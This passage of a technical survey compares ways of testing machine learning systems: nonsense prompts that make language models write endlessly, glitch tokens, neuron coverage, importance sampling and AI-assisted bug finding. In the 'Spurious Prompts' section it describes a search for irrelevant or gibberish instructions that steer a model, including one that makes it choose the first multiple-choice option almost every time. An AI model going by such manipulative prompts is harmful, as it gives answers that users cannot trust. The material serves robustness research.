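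The comparison between models also has limits. The ten models with public weights always picked the most probable next token, which tends to encourage repetition, while Claude and GPT-5.4 ran with their normal randomness. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the random prompts with a safety filter. If none of the blocked prompts is counted as producing a long answer, the rate of long answers among the rest is nearer 0.12%.

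Eshra and colleagues compared repeated estimates with ordinary random sampling in four settings, and the two agreed in all four. Their other results suggest that a single estimate can be off by about a factor of two. They put the chance that Qwen3-14B writes at least 20,000 tokens at 0.39%, but the chance that it writes at least 32,768 at 0.76%. The longer output can't be more likely on the same prompts, so either the estimates are noisy or the random choices that define the prompts differed between runs.

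### Answers that do not stop

Eshra and colleagues also published a selection of the answers, which illustrates the failures but does not show how common each kind is. Many of these answers contain an appropriate response but continue after it. DeepSeek's model tried to decode the characters, wrote "I'm confused" and that it should stop, then produced at least 17,000 more tokens. Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote that it should ask for clarification but kept analysing the string until it reached the limit. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a suitable reply and labelled it final, then repeatedly revised and relabelled it.

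Some answers repeated a pattern with small changes. Another answer from Qwen3.5-9B raised and rejected the idea of mentioning that the model could write code, stories and poems, then continued in the same form through dragons, unicorns, religion and parts of the body. It put more than 370 different concepts into the same sentence pattern. Other answers ended up repeating a single symbol. OLMo-3-7B correctly described the prompt as apparently encoded text, then repeated one Korean character thousands of times, followed by lion emoji until it reached the limit.

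A tester who reads only the final reply can miss long, repetitive reasoning. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning spent over 14,000 tokens mostly repeating itself in its reasoning, then gave a short, sensible reply that asked the user to clarify. In nearly every GPT-5.4 answer that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens and the user would have received no text. The repetition score, by contrast, can flag fairly harmless answers, such as a GPT-OSS-20B answer of only 636 tokens that ended in a polite request for clarification. A limit on total tokens catches the expensive cases and is easy to enforce in a deployed system, but it also cuts off legitimate long answers.

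Raising the token limit usually does not let the model finish. With DeepSeek's model, 16% of the prompts produced answers of at least 20,000 tokens and 11.5% produced answers of at least 100,000, so most of the answers that reached 20,000 tokens also reached 100,000.

### Tokens the model hardly saw in training

A language model may respond erratically to a token that hardly appeared in its training data, because the token's embedding stays close to its random starting values. Researchers call these glitch tokens. Developers choose a model's vocabulary of tokens before training, often from different text, so a string can be common enough in that text to become a token but rare in the training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that is a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

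Land and Bartolo (2024) searched systematically for glitch tokens by examining each model's weights for tokens whose embeddings resembled those of tokens never used in training. They then checked the candidates by asking the model to repeat them. Another 2024 study, summarised in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), covered 182,517 tokens in seven models and found candidates by grouping tokens with similar embeddings. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two later detectors. GlitchProber looks for unusual internal values when the model reads a token, and GlitchMiner uses gradients to find tokens that make the model's next prediction most uncertain. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs glitch tokens by splitting the affected text into different tokens, without changing the model's weights.

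Random characters almost never trigger these faults. A random string of 17 upper- and lower-case letters spells "SolidGoldMagikarp" about once in 10²⁹ tries. Random tokens work much better. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a prompt of 40 random tokens contains a given token about once in 2,500 tries. But a tester can instead try every token in turn, which takes 100,000 short prompts and misses none. Random sampling is useful for faults that need a particular combination of tokens, because there are far too many combinations to try them all.

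Glitch tokens may also help explain why, in RareTrap's results, prompts built from a model's own embeddings sometimes caused so many more failures. RareTrap's points stay fairly close to the average embedding, and researchers found some of the first glitch tokens by looking near that average, so the tool may pick such tokens unusually often. Eshra and colleagues did not test this.

### Random nonsense and selected nonsense

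Other tests use nonsense selected for its effect. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions that have nothing to do with a task but still change how well a model performs it. A language model wrote 24 candidate instructions about tone, ritual or an invented persona, and a filter removed any that mentioned the task. The researchers tested the rest on sample questions, kept the best five and had the language model write variations on them. After three rounds, they chose the instruction that performed best on one set of questions and measured accuracy with it on another.

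With these instructions, Qwen3.5-27B answered an average of 73.2% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for PromptWizard, which writes instructions for each specific task. Batorski and colleagues also searched for instructions that would make the model choose the first option in multiple-choice questions. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the model chose it 99.7% of the time with the best of these instructions and 92.2% of the time when directly ordered to.

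A second search used gibberish made mostly of digits, punctuation and unpronounceable groups of letters. On GPQA, the selected gibberish gave 55.2% accuracy, about the same as the readable instructions (54.4%) and well above the best ordinary prompt (41.1%). It was much worse at forcing the first option, at 56.7%. Judging by the scores, the test probably had only about 90 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The gibberish also included a little plain English specifying the answer format, which may account for some of the gain.

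Testing on fresh questions gives a fair estimate of how well the chosen instruction works, but not of how a typical piece of gibberish performs, because each search discarded nearly all its candidates. The effect was often specific to one task. OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, was 89.7% with instructions chosen for mathematics problems and 14.2% with those chosen for medical questions.

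To measure a model's sensitivity to random instructions, a tester would have to draw several hundred from a stated distribution, keep all of them, and report the spread of accuracy alongside the accuracy with no instruction. Batorski and colleagues used random, unrelated text as a baseline to show that their selected instructions were just as irrelevant to the task descriptions, but they did not report the models' accuracy when given that text.

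## Whether coverage guidance and input validity checks improve random tests

Random testing of a trained model is wasteful. Many inputs repeat behaviour that earlier inputs have shown, and some apparent failures occur on images so altered that they no longer have a correct label. Coverage guidance should reduce the repetition, and validity checks should remove the meaningless failures.

### Neuron coverage

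A fuzzer that keeps inputs for reaching new code gets little guidance from a network that runs the same code on every image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting the network's units instead. The tester chooses a threshold t, and

neuron coverage = (units whose output exceeds t on at least one test input) / (all units)

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* counts a unit as covered only if its output exceeds the threshold t on every input, but in the paper's text and experiments, one such input is enough.

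Suppose that a toy network has four units, which respond to wheels, the colour red, noses and eyes. Two pictures produce these outputs:

| Picture | Wheel | Red | Nose | Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Face | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

With t = 0.5, the car activates two of the four units, so coverage is 50%. The face activates the other two and brings coverage to 100%. With t = 0.75, the nose unit no longer counts as activated, and the same two pictures cover 75%.

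Pei and colleagues use units like these to explain why random tests miss faults. A network might mistake a clown for a car because of the red nose, and few random pictures show a clown. But the two pictures in the table reach 100% coverage, and neither shows a clown. Neuron coverage counts each unit separately and ignores which units are on together. Four units have 16 on/off combinations, and a digit classifier with 268 units has more than 10⁸⁰.

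When a network's layers had different output ranges, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. As a result, the most active unit in a layer always counts as covered, even if the input hardly affects it.

### The evidence from DeepXplore

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three each for handwritten digits, photographs, driving scenes, PDF files and Android apps. Ten inputs picked at random from the test data ran every line of each network's code. With an activation threshold of t = 0.75, the same ten inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the units. Even the full set of 10,000 digit images covered only 57.7% to 83.6%, depending on the network.

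Code coverage is useless as a guide here because it cannot rise after ten inputs. That doesn't show that activating more units finds more faults. Pei and colleagues also compared pairs of digit images, in which each image activated about 84 units. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active units on average, and images of different digits shared 46. Neuron coverage therefore reflects variety among the inputs to some extent, though a tester can get this kind of variety just by including every digit.

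Pei and colleagues' tool uses gradients to alter an image until similar networks disagree about it, and can add a reward for activating an unused neuron. In three experiments on digits, the reward raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues defended the reward because many disagreements have the same cause, and the images found with it were 7% to 30% more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the distance between each altered image and its own starting image, so two heavily altered images can count as diverse even if they expose the same fault.

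### When coverage runs out

A coverage measure stops guiding a fuzzer once the tests have covered almost everything. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100% neuron coverage. A different threshold may explain much of the gap between that result and the 10,000 digit images that covered at most 83.6%. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that, across eight networks, the same unaltered test images averaged 85.6% coverage with a threshold of 0, 22.8% with 0.2 and 1.2% with 0.75.

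A simple count of covered units could level off even sooner for a language model, which computes a value for every unit at every token. If a unit exceeds its threshold on one token in 500, and the tokens are independent, a single prompt of 1,000 tokens has an 86% chance of covering it.

Later criteria divide each unit's behaviour more finely. For k-multisection coverage, the tester records the range of a unit's outputs on the training data, splits it into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If the outputs run from −2 to 3 and k is 100, each section is 0.05 wide. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range, here below −2 or above 3.

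*DeepHunter* compares six coverage criteria for guiding one fuzzer. The fuzzer alters images by changing their brightness, contrast, blur or noise, or by shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating them. It keeps batches of altered images that raise coverage. The fuzzer ran for 24 hours with each criterion on each of seven networks. The table gives the results for four of the criteria. An error is an altered image that the network labels differently from the original.

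| Criterion guiding the fuzzer | Average coverage, before and after | Errors on three small digit networks | Errors on four larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3%, 33.9% | 14,500 | 5,000 |
| K-multisection coverage | 28.8%, 75.8% | 2,400 | 32,200 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.4%, 10.8% | 12,700 | 36,300 |
| Units that were among the least active in their layer | 28.2%, 32.2% | 16,300 | 37,900 |

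The gains in coverage are relative to the starting images. Unguided mutation would also have added some coverage, so the gains do not measure what the guidance contributed. K-multisection coverage had the largest gain, 47 points, but fuzzing with it found the fewest errors on the small networks.

Neuron coverage did worst on the larger networks. On one of them, ResNet-20, the fuzzer found no errors using neuron coverage, but at least 6,100 with each of the other five criteria. After 24 batches, no altered image activated a new unit, so the fuzzer stopped adding seeds. From then on, each new test image was only one change away from a stored image, and a single small change rarely caused an error. A finer criterion may therefore help partly because it accepts more images and lets changes accumulate, whatever kind of novelty it measures.

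### Coverage compared with robustness and defects

If neuron coverage measured the quality of testing, it should correlate with some other sign of quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) looked for such a correlation in 100 image classifiers. The researchers trained 25 networks, attacked each with three methods, and made three retrained versions of each network, one using the adversarial images from each attack. For all 100, they measured coverage on the standard test images and calculated the CLEVER score, an estimate of the smallest change to an image that could alter its label.

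The rank correlation between neuron coverage and this score was between −0.16 and −0.29. A value of −0.2 means that in 60% of pairs of networks, the one with higher coverage was less robust. This comparison uses the same tests on different networks, so it can't show which of two test sets is better. The retraining results are more relevant to that question. Adding the adversarial images to the test set raised neuron coverage more for some networks than for others, but those networks did not gain more robustness from retraining on adversarial images. Some of the study's correlations changed direction between families of networks, so other networks might have given somewhat different results.

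Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage by modifying two standard adversarial attacks to reward equal activation of all the units in a layer. Varying the settings produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They correlated coverage with the share of images that fooled the network, for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Both strongly positive correlations came from the same ten-layer digit network, while a similar network with five layers gave weak negative correlations under the same conditions.

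Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural, according to two automatic scores. Of 64 correlations with naturalness, 44 were unfavourable and one was strongly favourable. In some settings, the altered images pushed the network's answers towards a few classes, because images of those classes already activate more units.

These results partly reflect the design, because the added term competes with the attack. As Harel-Canada and colleagues increased the term's weight from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Adding a second aim may weaken an attack even if activating more units does no harm in itself. They warned against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, but did not call it useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that failing to separate the effects of coverage and attack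 also inflated earlier successes, and that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search.

This competition does not arise with unaltered images. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, found no correlation between coverage and faults in sets of natural test images. They grouped similar misclassified images and treated each group as one fault, to avoid counting the same weakness many times.

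A measure of the images themselves worked better. Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran each image through a separate, already trained network, which turned it into a vector of features. For a set of images whose vectors are the rows of a matrix V, they calculated

G = det(V Vᵀ)

G is the square of the volume that the vectors span. Two vectors of length 1 give G = 1 if they are at right angles, 0.25 if the angle between them is 30 degrees, and 0 if they are identical. In experiments with four datasets and five networks, sets with a higher G tended to contain more faults. A tester can calculate G without running the model under test, which helps when they can only afford to label some of a large random collection of images.

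### A replication with and without the coverage model

The most direct test of guidance is to run the same fuzzer with and without it. *MDPFuzz* (2021) describes a fuzzer for learned control policies, which are models that repeatedly choose an action, for example to steer a car. Each test is a starting situation, from which a simulator runs the policy until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The fuzzer mutates starting situations. It keeps a mutated one if the policy earns a lower reward than before, or if the resulting sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is unlike earlier sequences. It calculates how familiar a sequence is as

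d = p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] × …

where p is a probability density fitted to earlier runs. Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one, so a run with unusual steps gets a low d and the fuzzer keeps it.

The original experiments included ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Between hours four and twelve, the fuzzer found 37 more crashes when it used the measure of familiarity, but hardly any without it.

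Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious errors in the published code. In one task, the fuzzer stored the final state of each run instead of the starting one, so later tests could begin with a failure that had already happened. In another, about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing. The code for the version without coverage existed for only one of the four tasks, and it still spent time calculating coverage. With these errors fixed, the version without coverage found more failures in three of the four tasks.

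Mazouni and colleagues then rewrote the fuzzer from its published description, added three tasks and included purely random testing. They ran each method for 5,000 tests per task, with five repetitions, or three for the driving simulator CARLA. On all seven tasks, the fuzzer found at least as many failures without coverage guidance as with it. Without it, the fuzzer found 2.75 times as many failures on ACAS Xu and a third more on CARLA. Calculating coverage more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulation itself is slow. Changing the coverage model's settings made little difference.

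Both versions of the fuzzer found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, landing a spacecraft, all three methods did equally well. Only about 0.5% of starting situations led to failure in that task, so 5,000 random tests would find about 25 failures. Failures were clustered on a map of four million evenly spaced starting situations, which should have favoured the fuzzers. In two other tasks, the failures found by random testing appeared more widely spread than those found by the fuzzers, which were concentrated in a few clusters. A tester who wants different kinds of failure may therefore want to include some purely random tests.

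### Novelty and closeness to failure

The fuzzer without coverage still had guidance, because it kept mutations that lowered the policy's reward. A falling reward usually means that the policy is getting closer to a crash, whereas a new sequence of states may be harmless. The library fuzzer XAMT similarly favoured mutations that increased the disagreement between libraries.

Coverage guidance is useful when reaching new coverage is a step towards the fault, as it can be in byte-by-byte checks, in library functions that branch on their arguments, and in TensorFuzz's search for NaN. Neuron coverage has no such connection with wrong labels, because a newly active neuron may only reflect an ordinary feature of the image, such as a nose.

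A fuzzer that uses a proposed guidance signal needs to be compared with the same fuzzer without the signal and with random testing, all given the same running time. It is best to report results for equal numbers of tests as well, because equal running time hides any gain per test if the signal is slow to calculate. Results for equal numbers of tests are not enough alone, since they leave out the time spent calculating the signal.

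### Altered images without a correct label

Fuzzers for image classifiers usually assume that a small change should not alter the label. This assumption fails if the change turns a 7 into a 1 or an unrecognisable smudge. Even a small share of such images can account for most of the reported failures. For example, if 100 of 1,000 altered images are unrecognisable, and the classifier changes its answer on half of those but on only 2% of the rest, then 50 of the 68 reported failures are not faults.

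Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, measured how often this happens with three test generators: DeepXplore, a fuzzer called DLFuzz, and DeepConcolic, which combines runs of the network with symbolic reasoning. They applied the generators to eight classifiers of handwritten digits or photographed house numbers. They then trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its training images and can estimate how probable a new image is, and counted an image as invalid if its estimated probability was below a threshold. For handwritten digits, they set the threshold to separate digits from pictures of clothes, and the error rate was below 2% for each group.

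On average, 42% of the generated images were invalid, but the share depended heavily on the kind of change. When DeepXplore altered one rectangle of a handwritten digit, over 90% of the results were invalid. When it added small black patches, fewer than 1% were, probably because the background of these images is already black and the patches change little. The share of invalid images from DLFuzz ranged from under 1% to 46% on the digit networks and from 9% to 20% on the house-number networks. Every image from DeepConcolic was invalid.

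"Invalid" here means unlike the training data by the autoencoder's estimate, not unreadable. People could probably still read some of the digits with an altered rectangle, and a good classifier should too, so the share of meaningless images may be lower than 42%. The check also accepts images that look normal but no longer match their labels, such as a 7 that has turned into a 1.

The method does not suit every image dataset either. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to images like those it was trained on. Salehi and colleagues described this weakness in such models. Dola and colleagues chose datasets without this problem.

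### Coverage that rewards invalid images

In most ordinary programs, invalid input mainly runs the code that rejects it, so it adds little to the coverage of the rest. An image classifier has no separate rejection code, and the same units process valid and invalid images. In an example from Dola and colleagues, a hundred valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 of the 52 units in a digit network, and a hundred invalid ones activated 35, but the two sets together activated 42. A tester who looked only at coverage would conclude that the invalid images had improved the test set.

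Invalid images reached at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons across the networks, generators and four coverage criteria. A fuzzer that keeps whatever raises coverage will therefore tend to keep invalid images and mutate them. Boundary coverage probably makes this worse, because it rises when an input pushes a unit's output outside its range on the training data.

Dola and colleagues reduced the problem by adding the autoencoder's estimate to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search favoured probable images. This produced 5.6 times as many valid images for the handwritten-digit networks and 1.6 times as many for the house-number networks. The average time to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But they used the same autoencoder to guide the search and to check the results, so the figures do not show whether people would accept the images. A tester can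 check this by asking people to label a random sample of the reported failures without showing them the original labels. With 100 images, the estimated share of invalid ones has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Whether to filter inputs depends on the oracle. A test that compares labels needs images with a known correct label. Tests for crashes, endless answers or confident responses to nonsense need no correct label, and a validity filter would remove the inputs they are meant to try. The FlashFuzz experiments showed that for libraries, too, a higher share of valid inputs does not always mean more crashes found.

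## Random testing compared with adversarial search, AI code analysis and proof

Even with coverage guidance and validity checks, random testing still chooses inputs mostly by chance. Adversarial search leaves much less to chance because it steers towards inputs that cause failures. Language models can also look for faults by reading code, and they have recently begun to write proofs that cover every possible input to a program. Several groups have compared these methods with random testing on the same systems.

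### Learning from weaker agents

When an agent rarely fails, testers see few examples of what goes wrong. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using agents they had trained on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drives a car on a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, it controls a humanoid body that starts in a random standing pose, and it fails if the head drops below a fixed height. An episode is one run from one starting condition.

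They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. The finished humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough of its falls to learn from would have taken too long. Instead, they used existing records from the agent's training, when it was weaker and fell more often, so the predictor needed no extra episodes. Each record contains the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.

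To find a failure, a tester draws a batch of random starting conditions and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. The tester repeats this with a new batch until the agent fails. This saves time because predicting the risk is much faster than running a simulation. Using a new batch each time also limits the harm if the predictor is badly wrong about one condition.

The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find a first failure. Uesato and colleagues tested five agents per task, and the figures are for the median agent, with the range in brackets.

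| Task | Random starting conditions | Conditions chosen by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

Another method replayed the poses that had led to falls during training, starting with the most recent. On the humanoid, it took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. Replaying old failures therefore helped, but most of the gain came from a predictor that could identify risky poses it had not been trained on.

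Training the humanoid agent took 300,000 episodes. Suppose a tester runs another 300,000 random test episodes and sees no fall. By the 3/n rule, this supports a failure rate below one in 100,000. The median agent would complete that many episodes without a fall about 6.5% of the time, and the most reliable of the five agents about 19% of the time. The bound would be correct for both, but the tester would have no example of how they fall. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, the tester would need about 330,000 episodes for the median agent and 540,000 for the most reliable one, both more than the training took.

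Measuring the failure rate takes longer still. An estimate with a standard error of 10% needs about 100 failures, which would take 11 million random episodes on the median humanoid agent.

### Importance sampling

Tests chosen for their risk fail too often to give the failure rate directly. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight. If p(x) is the probability of drawing the starting condition x in ordinary use and q(x) is the probability of drawing it in the test, the weight is

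w = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number of all tests.

For example, suppose 1% of poses are risky and the agent falls from them once in 1,000 episodes, but never falls from the others. The true failure rate is one in 100,000, so 10,000 random episodes would probably include no falls. If the tester draws half of the 10,000 episodes from the risky poses, about five end in a fall. Risky poses are 50 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so each fall has a weight of 1/50. The estimated failure rate is 5 × (1/50) / 10,000, which is one in 100,000.

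Uesato and colleagues let the predictor decide how often to test each condition:

1. Draw a starting condition from the ordinary distribution and predict its failure probability, f.
2. Accept the condition with probability √f, and otherwise draw another. A predicted risk of 1% gives a 10% chance of acceptance, and a risk of one in a million gives a 0.1% chance.
3. Run the agent on the accepted condition. If it fails, add 1/√f to a running total, so a failure at the first of these risk levels adds 10 and one at the second adds 1,000.
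4. After the last episode, divide the total by the number of episodes and multiply by the average of √f over a large number of ordinary starting conditions.

They proved that the square root gives the least variable estimate if the predictions are exact. A higher power of f may work better if the predictor tends to overestimate the risk, and a lower power if it tends to underestimate it. Multiplying all the predictions by the same number doesn't change the estimate, because the change in step 3 cancels out in step 4. So although a predictor that has learned from weaker agents may well put the overall risk too high, it only has to get the relative risks of different conditions roughly right.

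The estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions) as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected. Uesato and colleagues report that, on the humanoid, the method reduced the computation needed for a reliable estimate from more than training required to a practical amount.

### When the weaker agents mislead

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. In the ideal case, a weaker agent falls 1,000 times as often from every pose, so the pattern of risk is the same for both agents and the predictor learns it 1,000 times faster from the weaker one. But an agent may acquire a new weakness late in training. The predictor would then rate the conditions that trigger it as safe, and the search would avoid them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's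 failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

The estimated failure rate would also be unreliable. In the example above, suppose that the other 99% of poses cause a fall once in 100,000 episodes, so the true rate is about two in 100,000. The 5,000 episodes from those poses have only a 5% chance of including such a fall. Without one, the estimate stays at about one in 100,000, half the true rate. A single such fall has a weight of 1.98 and raises the estimate to about 21 in 100,000. The estimate is unbiased, so these errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a tester who runs the procedure once will most likely get a figure that is too low. Running some purely random tests alongside it would help only if the overlooked failures are fairly common.

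RareTrap, the tool that tests language models with nonsense prompts, does not need weaker models, because the length or repetitiveness of an answer shows how close a prompt came to causing a failure. A fall or a collision gives no such partial score. Developers of language models usually have earlier versions of a model, so they could also try the approach of Uesato and colleagues. It is uncertain whether the assumption would hold, since later stages of training are meant to change how the model behaves and may introduce failures that earlier versions lacked.

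### Gradient search and coverage-guided tests

For an image classifier whose weights are available, a tester can follow the gradient and doesn't need to learn a predictor. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the classifier's error:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient)

On a linear classifier with d = 3,072 equally weighted inputs, this changes the score about √d ≈ 55 times as much as moving each pixel up or down by ε at random. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts with a small random change and takes many such steps.

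In 2020, Yan and colleagues (not the Yan of the GRIST study) compared PGD with DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer for images. PGD was better at finding errors and at producing images that made a network more robust after retraining. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on nine networks and four sets of images, and added FGSM. The gradient methods again found more errors.

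Yang and colleagues also tested whether images that raised coverage were more useful than those that did not. They retrained some networks on altered images that had raised coverage and others on altered images that had not, and found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting networks.

However, the fuzzer remained useful alongside the gradient methods. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks on images from the gradient methods, the networks still failed on DeepHunter's images. Retraining on DeepHunter's images did not fix the errors found by the gradient methods either. Yan and colleagues had already seen the first effect and attributed it to DeepHunter's ability to rotate and blur images, whereas PGD only adjusts pixel values.

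To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to adjusting pixel values. Retraining with gradient methods still did not repair the errors it found, so rotation and blurring can't be the whole explanation. The two methods may change pixels in different patterns. A gradient method picks a direction for each pixel separately, while a brightness change moves all pixels together. Ford and colleagues found something similar with altered contrast. A developer who has trained a network against adversarial examples therefore still has reason to test it with random alterations.

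### Failures without a gradient to follow

A gradient helps only if the output changes gradually on the way to the failure. Suppose a classifier with an unprotected softmax gives its two classes the scores 80 and 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the first class rounds to exactly 1, and its gradient is zero. Both stay the same if the first score rises to 85. At 89, the exponential overflows and the probability becomes NaN. A search that followed the gradient of the output would stop at 80, with no sign that the failure was close. GRIST and RANUM therefore follow the gradient of the exponential's input instead, and TensorFuzz looks for new internal values.

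Many faults in libraries and servers can't be found by following a gradient, including the crash that one integer caused in `torch.fmod` and failures that depend on the order in which requests reach a server. A tester can still guide the search with other signals, such as code coverage, memory use or a learned predictor. Uesato and colleagues needed only a record of which episodes had failed, not gradients from their simulators. Without any such signal, a search does no better than random testing, though reading the code may still reveal the fault.

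### A fuzzer and a language model on the same program

The most direct comparison between fuzzing and AI code analysis comes from Project Zero, a security research team at Google, though it did not test machine learning software. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google routinely runs on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, runs continuously on many machines. BigSleep, which is built around a language model, reviews new code changes once a day and writes a test program for any bug it finds.

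Groß counted the bugs that each tool reported between April and September 2026. The result depends on which reports count.

| Reports counted | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 45 | 37 |

BigSleep's total includes many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's 178 vulnerabilities include many duplicates. The reporting system matches crashes by the functions that were running at the time, so it can report the same bug twice if the crashes look slightly different. One such report disappeared on the day it was filed without any developer acting on it, most likely because a fix for another report had removed the same bug.

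Groß calls the final result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for BigSleep. If the counts vary between periods like counts of independent rare events, the difference of eight has a standard error of about nine, so it could be due to chance. Groß did not compare costs, because Google has not tuned either tool to find bugs as cheaply as possible.

Only 25% of the specific bugs appeared in both tools' reports. Comparing reports tends to underestimate the overlap, probably because once developers fix a bug that one tool has found, the other can no longer find it. Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments to see which vulnerabilities reported since 2023 both tools could have found, and put the overlap at about 60%. That still leaves a large share that only one of the tools could find, and Groß recommends using both.

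Before BigSleep started searching V8, years of fuzzing had already removed many of the bugs that Fuzzilli finds easily. On a program that nobody has fuzzed, a fuzzer might do much better at first. Both tools also focused on newly added code, which makes the comparison fairer but less informative about old bugs.

### Bugs that break unwritten rules

Fuzzers that detect crashes are poorly suited to finding logic bugs, in which a program runs normally but breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. This result ranks ways of using a language model, so it does not show how well random tests would do with a suitable oracle.

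A bug in `regex`, a text-search library for the programming language Rust, shows how much the oracle matters. The pattern `.abb|b` means "any character followed by abb, or else a single b", so it should match all of the text `zabb`, but an older version of the library returned only `b`. A programmer reported in an online discussion that a generic fuzzer had missed this bug, and used it to argue for tests written by hand. matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, replied by writing a small fuzzer for the purpose, which found a different bug in the same version and then this one. The original fuzzer had no oracle for wrong matches. For algorithms like this one, matklad recommends comparing results with a known right answer, for instance from a slower but simpler version of the same algorithm.

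This is weak evidence, as matklad admits, because the author already knew which bug to look for. The second bug is more convincing, since nobody had pointed it out. Besides the oracle, the choice of inputs probably mattered. A text has to end in `abb` to match the whole pattern in this way. A random four-letter text does so about once in 17,600 tries if it can use any lower-case letter, but once in 27 if it uses only a, b and z.

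Writing an oracle for every function is slow, but a language model can help. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, built an agent that reads a function's code and documentation, works out properties that should always hold, and writes random tests for them with the tool Hypothesis. If a test fails, the agent checks whether the fault is in the function or in the test. It also examines tests that pass. In one case it found that a passing test was suppressing every error, corrected the test, and exposed a bug.

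One of the bugs was in NumPy, the array library that much machine learning code uses. The function `numpy.random.wald` draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values, but it sometimes returned negative ones. The cause was catastrophic cancellation, the loss of accuracy from subtracting two nearly equal numbers. With seven significant digits, for example, 1,000.001 − 1,000.000 leaves only one reliable digit, and a rounding error can change the result's sign. The agent found the bug by testing whether the function's outputs were positive. Its proposed repair was wrong, but Maaz and colleagues found the unstable calculation and replaced it with one whose relative error was nearly ten orders of magnitude smaller. NumPy's developers accepted the change.

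Many of the agent's other reports were false alarms. It produced 984 reports on more than 100 Python packages. Maaz and colleagues checked 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs (margin of error about 14 percentage points) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Of the reports that a language model scored highest, 86% were valid. In one false alarm, the agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The developers explained that this was intended, because the function also supports an older calendar.

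Random testing and AI code analysis complement each other in this approach. The language model supplies the oracle that random testing lacks, and the random inputs test whether a suspected bug is real.

### From fuzz tests to proofs

A fuzzer tries a small sample of the possible inputs to a program, while a proof can cover all of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Theorem, a formal verification company, collaborated on the work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, each an existing fuzz test.

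Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the process works:

1. The researchers compile a library and its fuzz-test harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. They add checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
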